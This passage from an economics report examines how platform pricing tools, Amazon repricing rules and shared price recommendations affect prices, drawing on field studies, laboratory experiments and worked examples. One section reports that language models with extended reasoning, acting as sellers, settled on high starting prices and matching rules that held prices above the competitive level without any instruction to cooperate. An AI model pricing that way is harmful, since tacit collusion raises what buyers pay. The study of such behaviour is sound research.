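| Compared with owners who set their own prices | Platform sets the price | Owner can adjust it by up to 30% |
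|---|---|---|
| Owners leaving the platform | +30.5 points | about +15 points |
| Revenue | +53.2% | +51.4% |
| Hours rented | +135% | +100% |
| Revenue per hour rented | −26.2% | −12.9% |
| Revenue per mile driven | −36.1% | −23.3% |

Apart from the exit rates, these figures cover only owners who stayed, which makes full control look better because many owners who disliked it had left. About 39% left under full control and 24% under partial control, compared with 9% in the comparison group. If those who left had earned nothing, revenue per owner originally assigned would be only about 2% higher under full control than in the comparison group, and about 26% higher under partial control. This calculation is rough and assumes too little revenue, since owners earned something before leaving. But it suggests that the nearly equal revenue figures understate the advantage of letting owners adjust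 the price.

Renters gained from lower hourly prices, and the platform gained from higher revenue per remaining owner. Owners' profits are harder to judge, because they had to put many more miles on their cars to earn the extra money. Treated owners also offered their cars for fewer hours and cancelled more bookings, which harmed renters in ways the hourly price does not capture.

After the experiment, the platform adopted partial control across the whole market. Filippas and colleagues compared the change that followed with the change over the same weeks a year earlier. They estimate that hours rented rose by 27% to 53% and revenue by 11.8% to 19.5%, depending on how many weeks they included. The smallest revenue estimate could be due to chance. The gains were smaller than in the experiment, probably in part because some of the treated owners' extra business had come from other owners.

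Few owners needed much freedom to change the platform's price. By the end of the experiment, 41.8% of those with partial control had raised it, and over the year and a half after the wider launch the average increase was only 3% to 6%. The right to adjust the price seems to have mattered most to a minority of owners with high costs, who might otherwise have left the platform.

The theoretical paper *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms* finds that a platform paid by commission can do better either by setting prices itself or by letting sellers set them, so the results above don't mean that sellers should always have the final say. Sellers know their own costs, while the platform can correct prices when competition between sellers is too weak or too strong. But correcting for competition that is "too strong" means raising prices, which competition law would hardly count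 as a benefit to buyers.

### Smart Pricing and the earnings of Black and white hosts

Airbnb hosts could choose whether to use Smart Pricing, so those who expected to lose from it could stay out. *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (Zhang, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) compared hosts who adopted the tool with hosts who did not, before and after its launch. The sample covered 9,396 randomly selected properties, mostly in seven large American cities, between July 2015 and August 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021). Among the 2,118 hosts who adopted the tool in that period, the average nightly rate fell by 5.7% and average daily revenue rose by 8.6%.

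Together, the two figures imply about 15% more booked nights. A host who used to sell 100 nights at $180 would now sell about 115 at $170, gaining roughly $100 in revenue for each extra night. That is well above the median hosting cost of $38 in Huang's San Francisco data, so most adopters probably made more profit. Their guests paid less, and Airbnb earned more commission. Some of the increase may not be due to the tool, though, since hosts who turn it on may also be improving their listings in other ways.

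Black hosts gained more from the tool than white hosts did. Before it appeared, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with comparable properties and locations. The two groups charged similar prices, but demand for Black hosts' properties was 20% lower. The researchers, who inferred each host's race from profile photographs, took this as a sign of racial bias among guests. Among adopters, Black hosts gained $13.92 a day and white hosts $5.22, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Racial revenue gap narrowed with AirBnb pricing algorithm*. The gap between them shrank by 71.3%, largely because demand for Black hosts' properties responded more strongly to lower prices.

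But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, and across all hosts the gap grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth to this difference in adoption, which cannot explain it alone. If 59 Black hosts adopt the tool for every 100 white hosts, in groups of equal size, the Black hosts gain a total of $821 a day and the white hosts $522, which would narrow the gap. Something else must have widened it. Adopters' lower prices may have drawn guests away from hosts who had not adopted, a group that included a larger share of Black hosts than of white hosts. If so, part of the 8.6% came from other hosts rather than from filling empty rooms.

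The recommendations of Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool did not depend on race. The tool pooled the data and suggested one price for similar properties. Because more white hosts used it, that price probably suited them better. An Airbnb spokesperson told Tech Brew that the company had built the tool partly to reduce the earnings gap, but Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team* found that Airbnb had not tracked whether the tool reduced it.

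A much less restrictive tool probably could not have produced the same gains. Smart Pricing was already optional, and hosts had found its predecessor, Price Tips, too much work. Independent software might have given similar help, but for a fee.

A later paper about Airbnb is more worrying, but its design cannot support conclusions about pricing tools. In *The New Age of Collusion?*, Piao (2023) studied a redesign that made prices easier to change and let hosts compare their own with the average for similar homes nearby. Piao collected listings in 35 American cities every quarter and compared fully booked hosts with hosts who still had free nights. Fully booked hosts tend to have more popular or cheaper homes, so the two groups would probably have priced differently even without the redesign. Piao also describes no variable for whether a host used the new features. The warning about collusion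 rests mainly on a general theorem that many outcomes, including high prices, are possible when the same sellers compete repeatedly. The theorem is a reason to investigate the redesign, but it is not evidence that the redesign raised prices.

### Faster price cuts and cheaper advertising on Amazon

Most goods on Amazon keep their value overnight, so filling unsold capacity matters less there. The main benefit claimed for repricing rules is speed. The shoe shop described earlier matched its rival's cut within 15 minutes. If its owner had checked rivals only once a week, customers might have kept paying the old price for days. Buyers gain and the shop earns less on each sale, although it may keep customers it would have lost. The platform gains only if the extra sales make up for the smaller commission on each.

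*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that market prices fell after sellers adopted repricing tools, which fits this account. But that fall does not justify every feature of the tools. In the laboratory market run by Hillenbrand and colleagues, ready-made strategies and warnings about price wars led participants to choose rules that kept prices higher. A supplier could leave these out and still offer fast undercutting.

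Zhao and Berman describe a less obvious way algorithms could benefit buyers on Amazon. When shoppers find searching tedious and look only at the first few results, sellers bid heavily for advertisements at the top of the page and recover the cost through higher prices. In simulations where learning algorithms chose both prices and advertising bids, the algorithms settled on lower bids. Sellers' costs fell and prices dropped below the competitive level, leaving both buyers and sellers better off. The platform lost advertising income but more than made up for it with commission on the additional sales.

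In Zhao and Berman's Amazon data, which covered about 2 million products, prices were lower where heavy use of algorithms coincided with high search costs, as predicted. But they had to infer who used algorithms, and product categories differ in many other ways that affect prices. The finding also concerns only that combination of conditions, so it does not establish that algorithms lower prices on Amazon generally. Where shoppers can search easily, sellers save less on advertisements and the usual concern about higher prices applies.

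Even where the effect is real, it would be awkward to use as an efficiency defence. Buyers pay less because sellers compete less hard for advertising space, and an authority might not want to encourage that. Amazon could lower sellers' costs more directly by charging less for advertisements.

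## How automatic repricing rules can keep prices high

Fast repricing software benefits buyers when a matching rule extends a rival's price cut to more of them within minutes. But that speed can also keep sellers from cutting prices at all, because a cut that rivals match almost at once wins few new customers.

### A price cut against three kinds of rival

In the small experimental market described earlier, a seller who cuts its price from 10 to 9 gains 4 once, then loses 0.5 in each later period if the rival matches the cut. The seller therefore ends up worse off if more than eight periods follow. Other rules lead to very different results.

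Suppose sellers A and B take turns changing their prices, as they do when one seller's software reacts to the other's last price change. Both are charging 10 when A's turn comes, and the table shows A's earnings over 50 periods, starting with that turn.

| B's rule | What follows if A cuts to 9 | A's expected earnings if it cuts | A's expected earnings if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change price | A makes every sale at 9 | 450 | 250 |
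| Match A's price | Both charge 9 | 229.50 | 250 |
| Always go 1 below A | The price falls to 2 within eight periods | 66 | 66 |

The cut raises A's earnings by 80% if the rival never reacts. If the rival always undercuts, and A also undercuts whenever it can, A earns the same whether it moves first or waits a turn, because the price war starts either way. Staying at 10 is worthwhile for A only when the rival uses the matching rule.

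Matching does not raise prices by itself. Two sellers who match each other's prices and start at 4 will stay at 4, so the starting price matters as much as the rule. Hillenbrand and colleagues compared every pair of the 67,068 distinct rules that sellers could build in this market. They found that sellers can sustain any shared price from 2 to 10 with rules that neither could earn more by changing. Sustaining a price above 2 requires a rule that reacts to the rival, such as one that keeps the seller's price while the seller holds the Buy Box and matches the rival's price after the seller loses it.

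B's rule follows A's price up as well as down, so A can also raise B's price by raising its own. Suppose A undercuts until B reaches 5 and then jumps back to 10. B makes one more sale at 5, moves up to 9, and the undercutting starts again. Each cycle lasts six periods, and A earns about 2.3 a period, compared with 1 if both prices stay at the bottom. B earns about 4.3 because it makes four of the six sales. Buyers pay 6.67 on average instead of 2. Some repricing companies sell this "resetting" strategy.

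### What people chose in the experiment

Hillenbrand and colleagues wanted to know which rules people would choose in this market and whether the software's design would influence their choices. In December 2025 they recruited participants online, and 483 pairs provided usable data. The two participants in each pair played five matches of 50 periods against each other. Participants earned about £7 on average, a little under half of it from a bonus that depended on their profits.

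Before each match, participants built a pricing rule on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing software. They chose a starting price and what the rule would do while they held the Buy Box, after they lost it, and if it would take the price outside the range from 2 to 10. For example, a participant could start at 8, keep the price while holding the Buy Box and go 1 below the rival's price after losing it. Participants could revise the rule between matches but not during one.

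Each pair saw one of six versions of the dashboard. The market price in the table is the lower of the two sellers' prices, averaged over all periods and matches.

| What the dashboard added | Average market price | Difference from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.43 | |
| A neutral chatbot adviser | 3.52 | +0.09 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 | +0.70 |
| The warning and a chatbot that favoured cooperation | 4.15 | +0.72 |
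| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | +0.83 |
| The warning and one recommended matching rule | 5.28 | +1.85 |

The neutral chatbot's effect could easily be due to chance, but the other effects are too large to be. The warning said that aggressive price-cutting could leave everyone earning less. It suggested starting high and matching the rival after losing the Buy Box, and mentioned that the other player could read the same advice. The last version explained that both sellers would earn more if both started at 10 and matched each other, and it had a button that filled in the rule. This version raised the market price by 54%, even though only 40% of the rules participants submitted were matching rules. On the plain dashboard, 8% were.

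Most of the increase came from higher starting prices. When Hillenbrand and colleagues account for the lower of each pair's two starting prices, the differences between the versions nearly disappear. Softer rules also kept prices up, especially when both sellers had started high.

The menu had no more effect than the warning alone, probably because one of its three rules was an undercutting rule and nearly a quarter of the rules participants submitted were of that type. About 30% were cycling rules like the one in the example, which participants rarely built themselves. A supplier can therefore change how a market behaves by choosing which rules to put on the menu, even though sellers can still build others.

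Some of the effect doesn't depend on both sellers seeing the same advice. Hillenbrand and colleagues took the rules from the first match and calculated how each would have performed against every rule built on the plain dashboard. When only one seller had seen the warning, the price was 0.33 higher, close to half the increase of 0.70 when both had seen it, which is roughly what one would expect if each seller's rule contributed separately. The recommended matching rule raised the price by 0.63 against such opponents, only a third of its effect when both sellers had the recommendation. Giving competitors the same recommendation therefore seems to raise prices by more than the sum of its separate effects on each seller, which is the concern in a hub-and-spoke case. The comparison is rough because the main results cover all five matches and these calculations cover only the first.

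### Language models as sellers

Hillenbrand and colleagues also had language models build the rules. The models used the plain dashboard's options and were instructed to maximise their own average profit. The study tested Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5, running Qwen and GLM with and without extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

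Llama's prices were lower than those of people using the plain dashboard. GLM-5 with reasoning produced the highest prices of any group, human or machine. The models with reasoning mostly chose a high starting price and a matching rule, although they had no instruction to cooperate.

Those results came from pairs in which both sellers used the same model. When the researchers mixed the models, the average price across 75 pairs was 3.55, about the same as for people on the plain dashboard. But in the 15 pairs where both sellers used reasoning, the average was 5.20, close to the price people reached with the one-button recommendation. Fifteen pairs is a small sample. A market would be more exposed to this effect if its sellers relied on similar models. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024 and the other two from February 2026, so the newer models better indicate what a seller would get today.

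This also casts doubt on the finding that chatbot advice made no difference to people. The advice came from Llama 3.3, the model that set the lowest prices when it acted as a seller. A stronger model might have given advice that kept prices higher.

### Price wars and resets on Amazon

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* provides the best field evidence on resetting. Musolff had data from a company that supplies repricing software to Amazon sellers, including the prices of up to twenty competing offers on each product. He compared the prices of 27,314 offers, mostly from 2019 and early 2020, before and after the seller switched on the software. The comparison allowed for permanent differences between offers and for changes that affected all offers on the same date.

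| Days after the seller switched on repricing | Seller's own price | Lowest price on the product page | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7% | no change | +6 points |
| 15 | −12% | −4% | +11 points |
| 60 | −15% | −9% | +9 points |

After a seller switched on the repricing software, its price fell at once and the market price followed over the next two months, consistent with rivals responding gradually. Sellers held the Buy Box for longer but may not have made more profit. For 4,035 offers with data on sales and costs, both sales and profits fell. Musolff warns that these sellers were not typical, but the result would explain why customers of repricing companies wanted a way out of price wars.

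Musolff examined the settings of popular repricers in about 2022 and found that all of them could undercut a rival and most could also reset the price to a higher level. On Informed, a seller could tell the software to return to the maximum price when a competitor reached the seller's minimum. Informed also offered a "Smart Price Reset", which raised the price during the hours with the fewest sales "in order to help drive prices up". Seller Snap's "Yo-Yo" rule could set the maximum price for 20 minutes in every three hours. A seller who resets at a quiet time loses few sales, while a rival's undercutting software will still raise its price in response.

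Musolff used the same before-and-after method to measure the effect of resetting on prices in markets with two to five serious competitors. The Buy Box price was about 3% higher after 30 days, 5% after 60 and 8% after 90, and the eventual increase was 11.4%. The resetting seller's lowest price of the day had also risen by 11% after 90 days, so buyers could not avoid the increase by waiting for the bottom of the cycle. Sellers choose when to start resetting, so some other change could have raised prices at the same time. But coincidence is less likely because market prices had been roughly flat in the month before.

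In crowded markets, the effects on rivals and on the market price were weaker and less clear, possibly because, as in Musolff's theoretical model, two or more sellers who always undercut the lowest price keep undercutting each other and ignore a seller who has raised its price again. In the model, a price cycle can survive with three sellers if only one of them always undercuts.

The cycles were rare, but Musolff defined them strictly. A cycle needed at least seven consecutive price cuts and had to belong to a run of at least four cycles. By that definition, exactly one offer on a product was cycling 1.49% of the time. The method misses many real cycles and can't detect matching. If two sellers match each other, their prices may settle near the joint-profit price and stay there. Without reliable data on costs, a stable high price looks much like a stable competitive one, which is one reason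 for authorities to test the rules as well as watch prices. The low number of cycles shows that resetting was uncommon in 2019, but not how often sellers kept prices high by matching.

### When two algorithms meet

A European study suggests something similar. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi (2021) collected more than two months of prices for around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Philip Hanspach is also an author of the 2024 journal version.

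Wieting and Sapi found that Buy Box prices were particularly high when two algorithmic sellers competed and the number of sellers was moderate. With enough competitors, algorithmic sellers lowered the Buy Box price. They also lowered it where they had no competition, which collusion can't explain. Wieting and Sapi suggest that managers with thousands of products can't adjust each price by hand, so they leave some too high, and that the software corrects this.

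Algorithmic sellers were also more likely to win the Buy Box, so more buyers saw their prices. The pattern fits tacit collusion but doesn't prove it, because sellers choose which products to automate and may prefer those that already have high margins.

German petrol stations are a useful comparison, although they do not sell through a marketplace. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), margins rose in places with two stations once both adopted pricing software, but did not change at stations without a local competitor. If the software had only helped stations find a more profitable price, the isolated stations should have gained too.

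### How one fast seller can raise prices

In the examples so far, sellers avoid price cuts because they expect to lose money in later periods. A difference in how quickly sellers reprice can raise prices even without that expectation. In the commission example, each of the two sellers sells 100 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If costs and commission are zero, the competitive price is 33.

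Suppose one seller changes its price once a week, while the other uses software that matches any change at once. The slow seller knows that the rival's price will always equal its own, so it expects to sell 100 − p units at price p. It earns most at 50, the joint-profit price. Cutting its price would not win customers from the rival, even briefly.

The fast seller earns 2,500, compared with 2,222 at the competitive price. With the slow seller at 50, it could earn about 2,812 by dropping its price to 37.50. But if its software always chose the most profitable reply, the slow seller would anticipate this and charge only 36, and the fast seller would earn 2,302. The matching rule is more profitable because the fast seller has committed to it in advance and the slow seller can count on it.

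In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) present a formal model in which a single firm with better pricing technology can enable all firms to charge more. They also studied hourly prices from five large online retailers, some of which could change prices much more often than others, and found that price differences between the retailers were related to these differences in speed. The retailers ran their own shops, but sellers on a marketplace also differ in speed when some automate their pricing and others change prices by hand.

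### From two sellers to many

Most of the laboratory evidence and the examples involve two sellers, while a popular product on Amazon may have many. More sellers make a price cut more tempting, because each has a smaller share to lose. In the earlier market with one sale per period, if n sellers all charge 10, each expects to earn 10/n per period. A seller who cuts to 9 earns 9 − 10/n more in the first period. If all the others then match, that seller earns 1/n less in each later period, so the cut is unprofitable if more than 9n − 10 periods follow.

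| Number of sellers | Periods needed to cancel the gain | Time, if rivals match within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 hours |
| 5 | 35 | just under 9 hours |
| 10 | 80 | 20 hours |

With fast software, even as many as ten sellers could make a price cut unprofitable within a day, but only if all the others matched it. A single seller who always undercuts, or who has lower costs and a fixed low price, is enough to stop matching from keeping prices high, and a large group is more likely to include one. This fits the evidence from Amazon and Bol.com, where the signs of higher prices faded in markets with many sellers.

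The laboratory market also exaggerates the rewards of high prices. One unit sells in every period even at a price of 10, whereas real buyers would go to another website or buy a different shoe. The sellers have no costs, both know the maximum price, and cooperation can earn them five times the competitive profit. A shop that pays $60 wholesale for a shoe can't cut its price from $90 to $2 in a price war, so it has less to gain from avoiding one.

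Other differences between the experiment and real marketplaces could make the effect larger or smaller. The participants were not professional sellers, and a professional might see through a supplier's warning or already know how to avoid a price war. Real sellers can also change a rule at any time, which makes their response less predictable than it was in the experiment. Practice did not remove the effect, though, and in the last of the five matches prices were still clearly higher with the menu or the recommended rule than with the plain dashboard.

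The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tool's design can raise prices, because the researchers assigned the dashboards at random and could see every rule. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Musolff's 11.4% is a better starting point, but it comes from a particular strategy used in small Amazon markets several years ago.

### Steering buyers to the seller who cuts

A marketplace can change these incentives because it decides which offers buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two rules that steer buyers to cheaper sellers.

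Under the simpler rule, buyers see only a fixed number of the cheapest offers. If sellers compete normally, they cut their prices to cost to stay visible. Buyers lose some choice, but in the model they still gain when the platform hides up to about 63% of the products. But if sellers keep colluding, prices fall too little to make up for the reduced choice, and buyers are worse off. The loss of choice matters for holiday flats, which all differ, but hardly matters when several shops sell the same shoe. Amazon's Buy Box already resembles this rule with a single seller on display.

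When a marketplace shows buyers only one seller, collusion is harder to maintain because a seller can briefly take the whole market by cutting its price. In the model, collusion among n sellers can still last if they value a dollar of profit next period at 1 − 1/n dollars or more now, which is 80 cents for five sellers. Automatic repricing makes this condition easy to meet, because sellers value profit 15 minutes from now almost as highly as profit now.

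The second rule also takes past prices into account. A seller that cuts its price gets extra visibility and keeps it as long as it does not raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. A rival can therefore no longer win back lost sales just by matching the cut.

Suppose the margin is 4 in the market with prices from 2 to 10. If A cuts its price from 10 to 6, B can't take the Buy Box, because it would have to charge less than 2. A then earns 6 in every period instead of 5, so the shared price of 10 can't be sustained, however long the market lasts. But the margin also protects A from a rival willing to sell at 5, so a platform that sets it too wide loses part of the benefit.

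Johnson and colleagues tested both rules in simulations where sellers used Q-learning, in which software tries different prices and gradually favours those that have earned more. Without steering, the algorithms typically settled on prices above the competitive level. The simple rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to benefit buyers. In some cases it raised consumer surplus by more than 35%. The rule that rewarded past price cuts worked much better and sometimes raised consumer surplus by more than 75%.

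Those percentages come from one simulated market, and most marketplace sellers use fixed rules that do not learn. The same logic could still apply to them, because steering changes who makes the sale, whatever software the sellers use. But a seller with a fixed rule would have to notice that cutting its price had become profitable and change the rule by hand.

The platform also needs a reason to introduce such a system. Johnson and colleagues find that steering can raise the platform's profit, depending on how it earns its money, and they do not argue that the law should require it. An authority could instead target the tool, as with the removal of the "match" option in Türkiye. That would take away the simplest way to hold a shared price, but sellers could still use resets. A rule that undercuts a rival by one cent also removes most of the rival's reward for cutting its price.

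### When algorithms also choose advertising bids

Coordination between algorithms does not have to raise prices if it lowers sellers' costs. Zhao and Berman found in simulations that learning algorithms could coordinate on lower advertising bids, which reduced sellers' costs and pushed prices below the competitive level.

One model has two sellers, one advertising position at the top of the page and two ordinary listings below it. Some shoppers look only at the top position, so the sellers bid against each other to appear there. If they could agree, they would both bid nothing and divide the market. The sellers' algorithms move towards that outcome without an agreement. The sellers would also like to charge more, but when many shoppers look only at the top position, they gain more by spending less on advertising than by raising prices.

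The platform's response could change the result. Zhao and Berman find that setting a higher minimum bid leads the algorithms to coordinate on even lower bids, which reduces advertising income further. A higher commission recovers some of the lost income, and in the simulations sellers and buyers are still better off.

The lower prices in Zhao and Berman's Amazon data fit the model, but the data do not show that lower advertising bids caused them. The repricing rules discussed in this section don't set advertising bids, so sellers who use them don't get this saving. Before accepting this argument, an authority should check whether a tool controls bids as well as prices, and whether shoppers for the product stop at the first few results.

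## How shared recommendations can keep prices high

A repricing rule reacts to a price that a rival has already set, but a price recommendation can influence competing sellers before any of them sets a price. Suppose most hosts in a neighbourhood would charge about $170 for a Saturday in June, and Airbnb suggests $200 to all of them. The hosts might settle on $200 because each expects the others to see a similar figure. They might treat the suggestion as information about demand, since Airbnb sees searches and bookings across the area and each host sees only their own. Or Airbnb might have chosen $200 because a cheaper flat would take bookings from its neighbours, which a host pricing alone would count as a gain.

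A single tool can suggest the same price to all sellers, pool their data and have one designer, but these features call for different remedies. For instance, a ban on pooling sellers' private data would still let a platform suggest the same price to everyone. A ban on collusion would not address pooled data, which can hurt buyers even when there is only one seller.

### When information alone harms buyers

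A hypothetical seller with no costs and no rivals can sell 60 − p units at price p on a quiet day and 100 − p on a busy one, and the two kinds of day are equally common. If the seller can't tell them apart, it faces average demand of 80 − p and charges 40. With a forecast, it charges 30 on quiet days and 50 on busy ones.

| | No forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Price on quiet days | 40 | 30 |
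| Price on busy days | 40 | 50 |
| Average units sold | 40 | 40 |
| Average revenue | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| Average consumer surplus | 1,000 | 850 |

The average of the two prices is still 40, but the increase comes on the days when most people buy. Buyers lose 150 and the seller gains 100, so the forecast also reduces total welfare. Some units now go to quiet-day buyers who value them at 30 to 40 instead of busy-day buyers who value them at 40 to 50.

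In the earlier example of the host, a forecast helped buyers because it filled nights that would otherwise have stood empty. Whether a forecast helps buyers depends on how weak demand is on quiet days. If busy-day demand stays at 100 − p, the dividing line is where the most anyone would pay on a quiet day is about 41. Below that, a seller without a forecast makes no sales on quiet days, and buyers gain from better information. Above it, a seller without a forecast picks a compromise price that suits busy-day buyers, who lose when the seller learns more. An authority assessing a forecasting tool would therefore want to know how much sellers sold on quiet days without it.

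### How much a platform would choose to reveal

Hickok studies what a platform that earns a commission would tell its sellers. In the model, only the platform can learn the level of demand. It decides in advance how its software will turn that knowledge into recommendations, which all sellers can see. The software can give a different recommendation for each level of demand or the same one for several levels. Sellers know how the software works and follow a recommendation only if it is their most profitable choice given what it reveals about demand.

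The platform and the sellers want different prices, as the commission example showed, which gives the platform a reason to bias its advice. But sellers who know how the software works would correct for advice that was always too low or too high. The platform can influence them only by giving vague advice, which makes prices fit demand less well.

Suppose the platform identifies half of the quiet days in the example above and gives no forecast on any other day. The seller charges 30 when told that a day is quiet and about 43 otherwise. Average revenue is 1,633 and average consumer surplus is 950, both between the figures for no forecast and a full forecast. Hickok proves that this pattern holds more generally in the model, where full information is the best policy for the platform and the worst for buyers, whatever the sellers' costs or the commission rate.

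Hickok obtains the same result for two competing sellers. Each buyer prefers one of them, and the competitive price equals cost plus an amount that depends on how reluctant buyers are to switch. Suppose costs are zero and that amount is 10 on half of the days and 30 on the other half. Sellers who know which kind of day it is charge 10 and 30, an average of 20. Sellers who don't know charge 15 every day, because a higher price would lose them too many customers on days when buyers switch easily. The information therefore raises the average price by a third without any collusion.

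These results depend on strong assumptions. Demand is linear, and some buyers remain at every price sellers might charge, even when demand is weakest. That excludes the empty nights when a forecast helps buyers. In the version with competing sellers, every buyer buys from one of them, so a lower price cannot attract new buyers. The sellers also set the best price they can with the information they have, whereas many of the San Francisco hosts in Huang's study did not. Hickok concludes that a regulator who cares only about buyers should ban platform recommendations. That follows from the model, but it would be a poor rule for a marketplace with many idle cars or empty rooms.

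Hickok also simulated two sellers who used Q-learning, the trial-and-error software described earlier, to set their prices. Demand varied among five levels. In one version the platform's message revealed the current level, and in the other the message was random. The algorithms started with no information about what the message meant, so they had to learn whether it was useful. The table gives averages from 1,000 runs of each version.

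| | Random message | Informative message |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| Collusion level (0 = competitive price, 1 = joint-profit price) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Average revenue | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Average consumer surplus | 5.32 | 3.69 |

Consumer surplus fell by 31%. Hickok attributes 55% of the loss to prices that followed demand and 45% to greater collusion between the algorithms. When demand was strongest, the average price rose from about 1.6 to 1.8. When demand was weakest, the price hardly changed, although it should have fallen if the algorithms had learned only to follow demand.

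The 31% fall in consumer surplus looks too large for a 6% price rise. The usual formula for this type of demand, applied to Hickok's average prices, gives a fall of roughly 14%. The direction of the result is more dependable than its size. It suggests that a platform's forecasts could make sellers' own pricing software better at colluding, even if the platform doesn't intend this.

### Whether sellers can believe the platform

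Hickok assumes the platform commits to a system and can't quietly change it. Pavlov and Berman (2019), in *Price Manipulation in Peer-to-Peer Markets and the Sharing Economy*, treat a recommendation as cheap talk, meaning the platform can say whatever suits it at the time. Sellers then have to ask whether the platform would gain by misleading them.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells a − 2p + r units, where p is the seller's own price and r is the rival's. Only the platform knows a, the level of demand. If the sellers believe what the platform tells them, they charge a/3, but the platform would prefer them to charge a/2, so it has an incentive to exaggerate demand. The table shows what happens on a quiet day if the platform claims that a is 100.

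| True demand on the quiet day | Price if the platform tells the truth | Price if it claims a = 100 | Revenue per seller if truthful | Revenue per seller if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 60 | 20 | 33 | 800 | 889 |
| a = 40 | 13 | 33 | 356 | 222 |

When quiet demand is 60, the platform profits from exaggerating demand, so sensible sellers ignore its recommendations. When quiet demand is 40, the exaggerated price would drive away too many buyers, so the platform earns more by telling the truth. In this example, sellers can trust the platform only if busy demand is more than twice quiet demand. Pavlov and Berman similarly find in their own model that recommendations are credible when total demand varies a lot. In that case, the platform often earns more by recommending prices than by setting them itself.

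Hickok describes Pavlov and Berman as finding that price recommendations can help buyers, because they encourage platforms to leave pricing to competing sellers. But Pavlov and Berman write in their own summary that buyers receive lower surplus with recommendations, and prefer either central pricing or competition without recommendations. The two papers therefore disagree less about buyers than Hickok suggests. They differ on the platform's ability to commit. In Hickok's model, the platform can always make its advice credible, while in Pavlov and Berman's it can do so only when demand is variable enough.

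Real platforms probably fall between the two models. Airbnb's software suggests prices for many nights, so hosts can learn from experience whether its advice is profitable, but the company can retrain the software without telling them. A rule requiring platforms to publish how they calculate their recommendations could hurt buyers. It would give sellers more reason to trust the recommendations, and in both models buyers can lose when sellers act on credible advice.

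### An experiment with the information removed

Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, tested the effect of shared price recommendations on their own. The recommendations carried no information about demand, so they could affect prices only by helping sellers coordinate. In Düsseldorf, 162 participants acted as sellers in markets of three and set whole-number prices from 1 to 10. In each round, 30 computerised buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller. Sellers had no costs, the competitive price was 1, and the price that maximised joint profit was 10.

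Participants played three matches against different people. They knew that each match had a 5% chance of ending after every round, and the matches lasted 27, 8 and 18 rounds. A third received no recommendations. The others saw one every round, and it was the same for all three sellers. They knew that they could ignore it and that the software was designed to increase the sellers' joint profits over time.

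The recommendations came in two versions. The strict version suggested a price of 10 until a seller charged a different price, then suggested 1 for three rounds as a punishment and went back to 10. The soft version suggested 10 whenever all three sellers had just charged the same price, and otherwise suggested the lowest price any of them had charged.

If all three sellers charge 10, each earns 100 a round. Under the strict version, a seller who cuts to 9 earns 270 once and then 10 in each of the three punishment rounds, for a total of 300 over four rounds instead of 400. Under the soft version, the same cut earns 270 and then 90 before the recommendation returns to 10, for a total of 360 over two rounds instead of 200. A seller who expects the others to follow the advice should therefore obey the strict version and undercut the soft one. Hunold and Werner still thought the soft version might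 work, because people in earlier experiments had tended to prefer mild punishments.

The recommendations influenced individual prices. When the strict version suggested a price 1 higher, sellers charged about 0.57 more on average, compared with 0.22 under the soft version. But in 86% of the markets, at least one seller departed from the first recommendation of 10. Participants charged 3.55 less than the software suggested when it recommended 10, and 1.77 more during punishments.

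For each version, the researchers divided participants into six groups of nine, who met one another in different combinations. The table shows how the average market price varied between the groups.

| | No recommendation | Strict version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group average | 4.94 | 7.96 | 3.50 |
| Median group average | 4.42 | 4.71 | 2.77 |
| Lowest group average | 2.62 | 1.45 | 1.71 |

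The soft version clearly lowered prices. After the first undercut, its next recommendation was usually still high enough to be worth undercutting again, and prices in many markets fell to 1. Since all the sellers were then charging the same price, the software went back to recommending 10, but the sellers ignored it.

The strict version had no detectable effect on the average price, though with only six groups for each version, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. Outcomes varied much more under the strict version. Some groups coordinated well, while others kept setting off punishments and never recovered. Prices fell most in markets where sellers said in a questionnaire that they were unwilling to punish unfair behaviour. Hunold and Werner warn that a provider who knew its sellers well could direct collusive advice at those most likely to follow it.

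These results are more reassuring than those of Hillenbrand and colleagues, whose one-button recommendation raised prices considerably. But in that study the software carried out the recommended rule in every round, and each market had only two sellers. Hunold and Werner's participants had to decide each round whether to trust two other people. A suggested price seems to be a weak way to coordinate when sellers act on it by hand. It might be stronger on a real marketplace, as Hunold and Werner suspect, because sellers would also follow it as a guide to demand.

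### One developer for competing sellers

A software company that sells a pricing tool to competing firms can take account of how one client's price affects another's sales. Competition authorities have worried that the company would raise all its clients' prices, which would make the tool more profitable to own. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, finds that a company paid a fixed licence fee would not raise the average price, but that buyers would still be worse off.

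Harrington's reasoning applies to the two-seller market used above. Suppose a is 60 on quiet days and 100 on busy days, and a seller needs the right software to tell which kind of day it is. The last column shows the prices that make the developer's software most valuable to a seller whose rival also uses it.

| | Nobody can track demand | Each seller designs its own software | One developer supplies both sellers |
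|---|---|---|---|
| Price on quiet days | 26.67 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| Price on busy days | 26.67 | 33.33 | 36.67 |
| Average profit per seller, before any fee | 1,422 | 1,511 | 1,522 |
| Average consumer surplus per seller | 1,622 | 1,511 | 1,472 |

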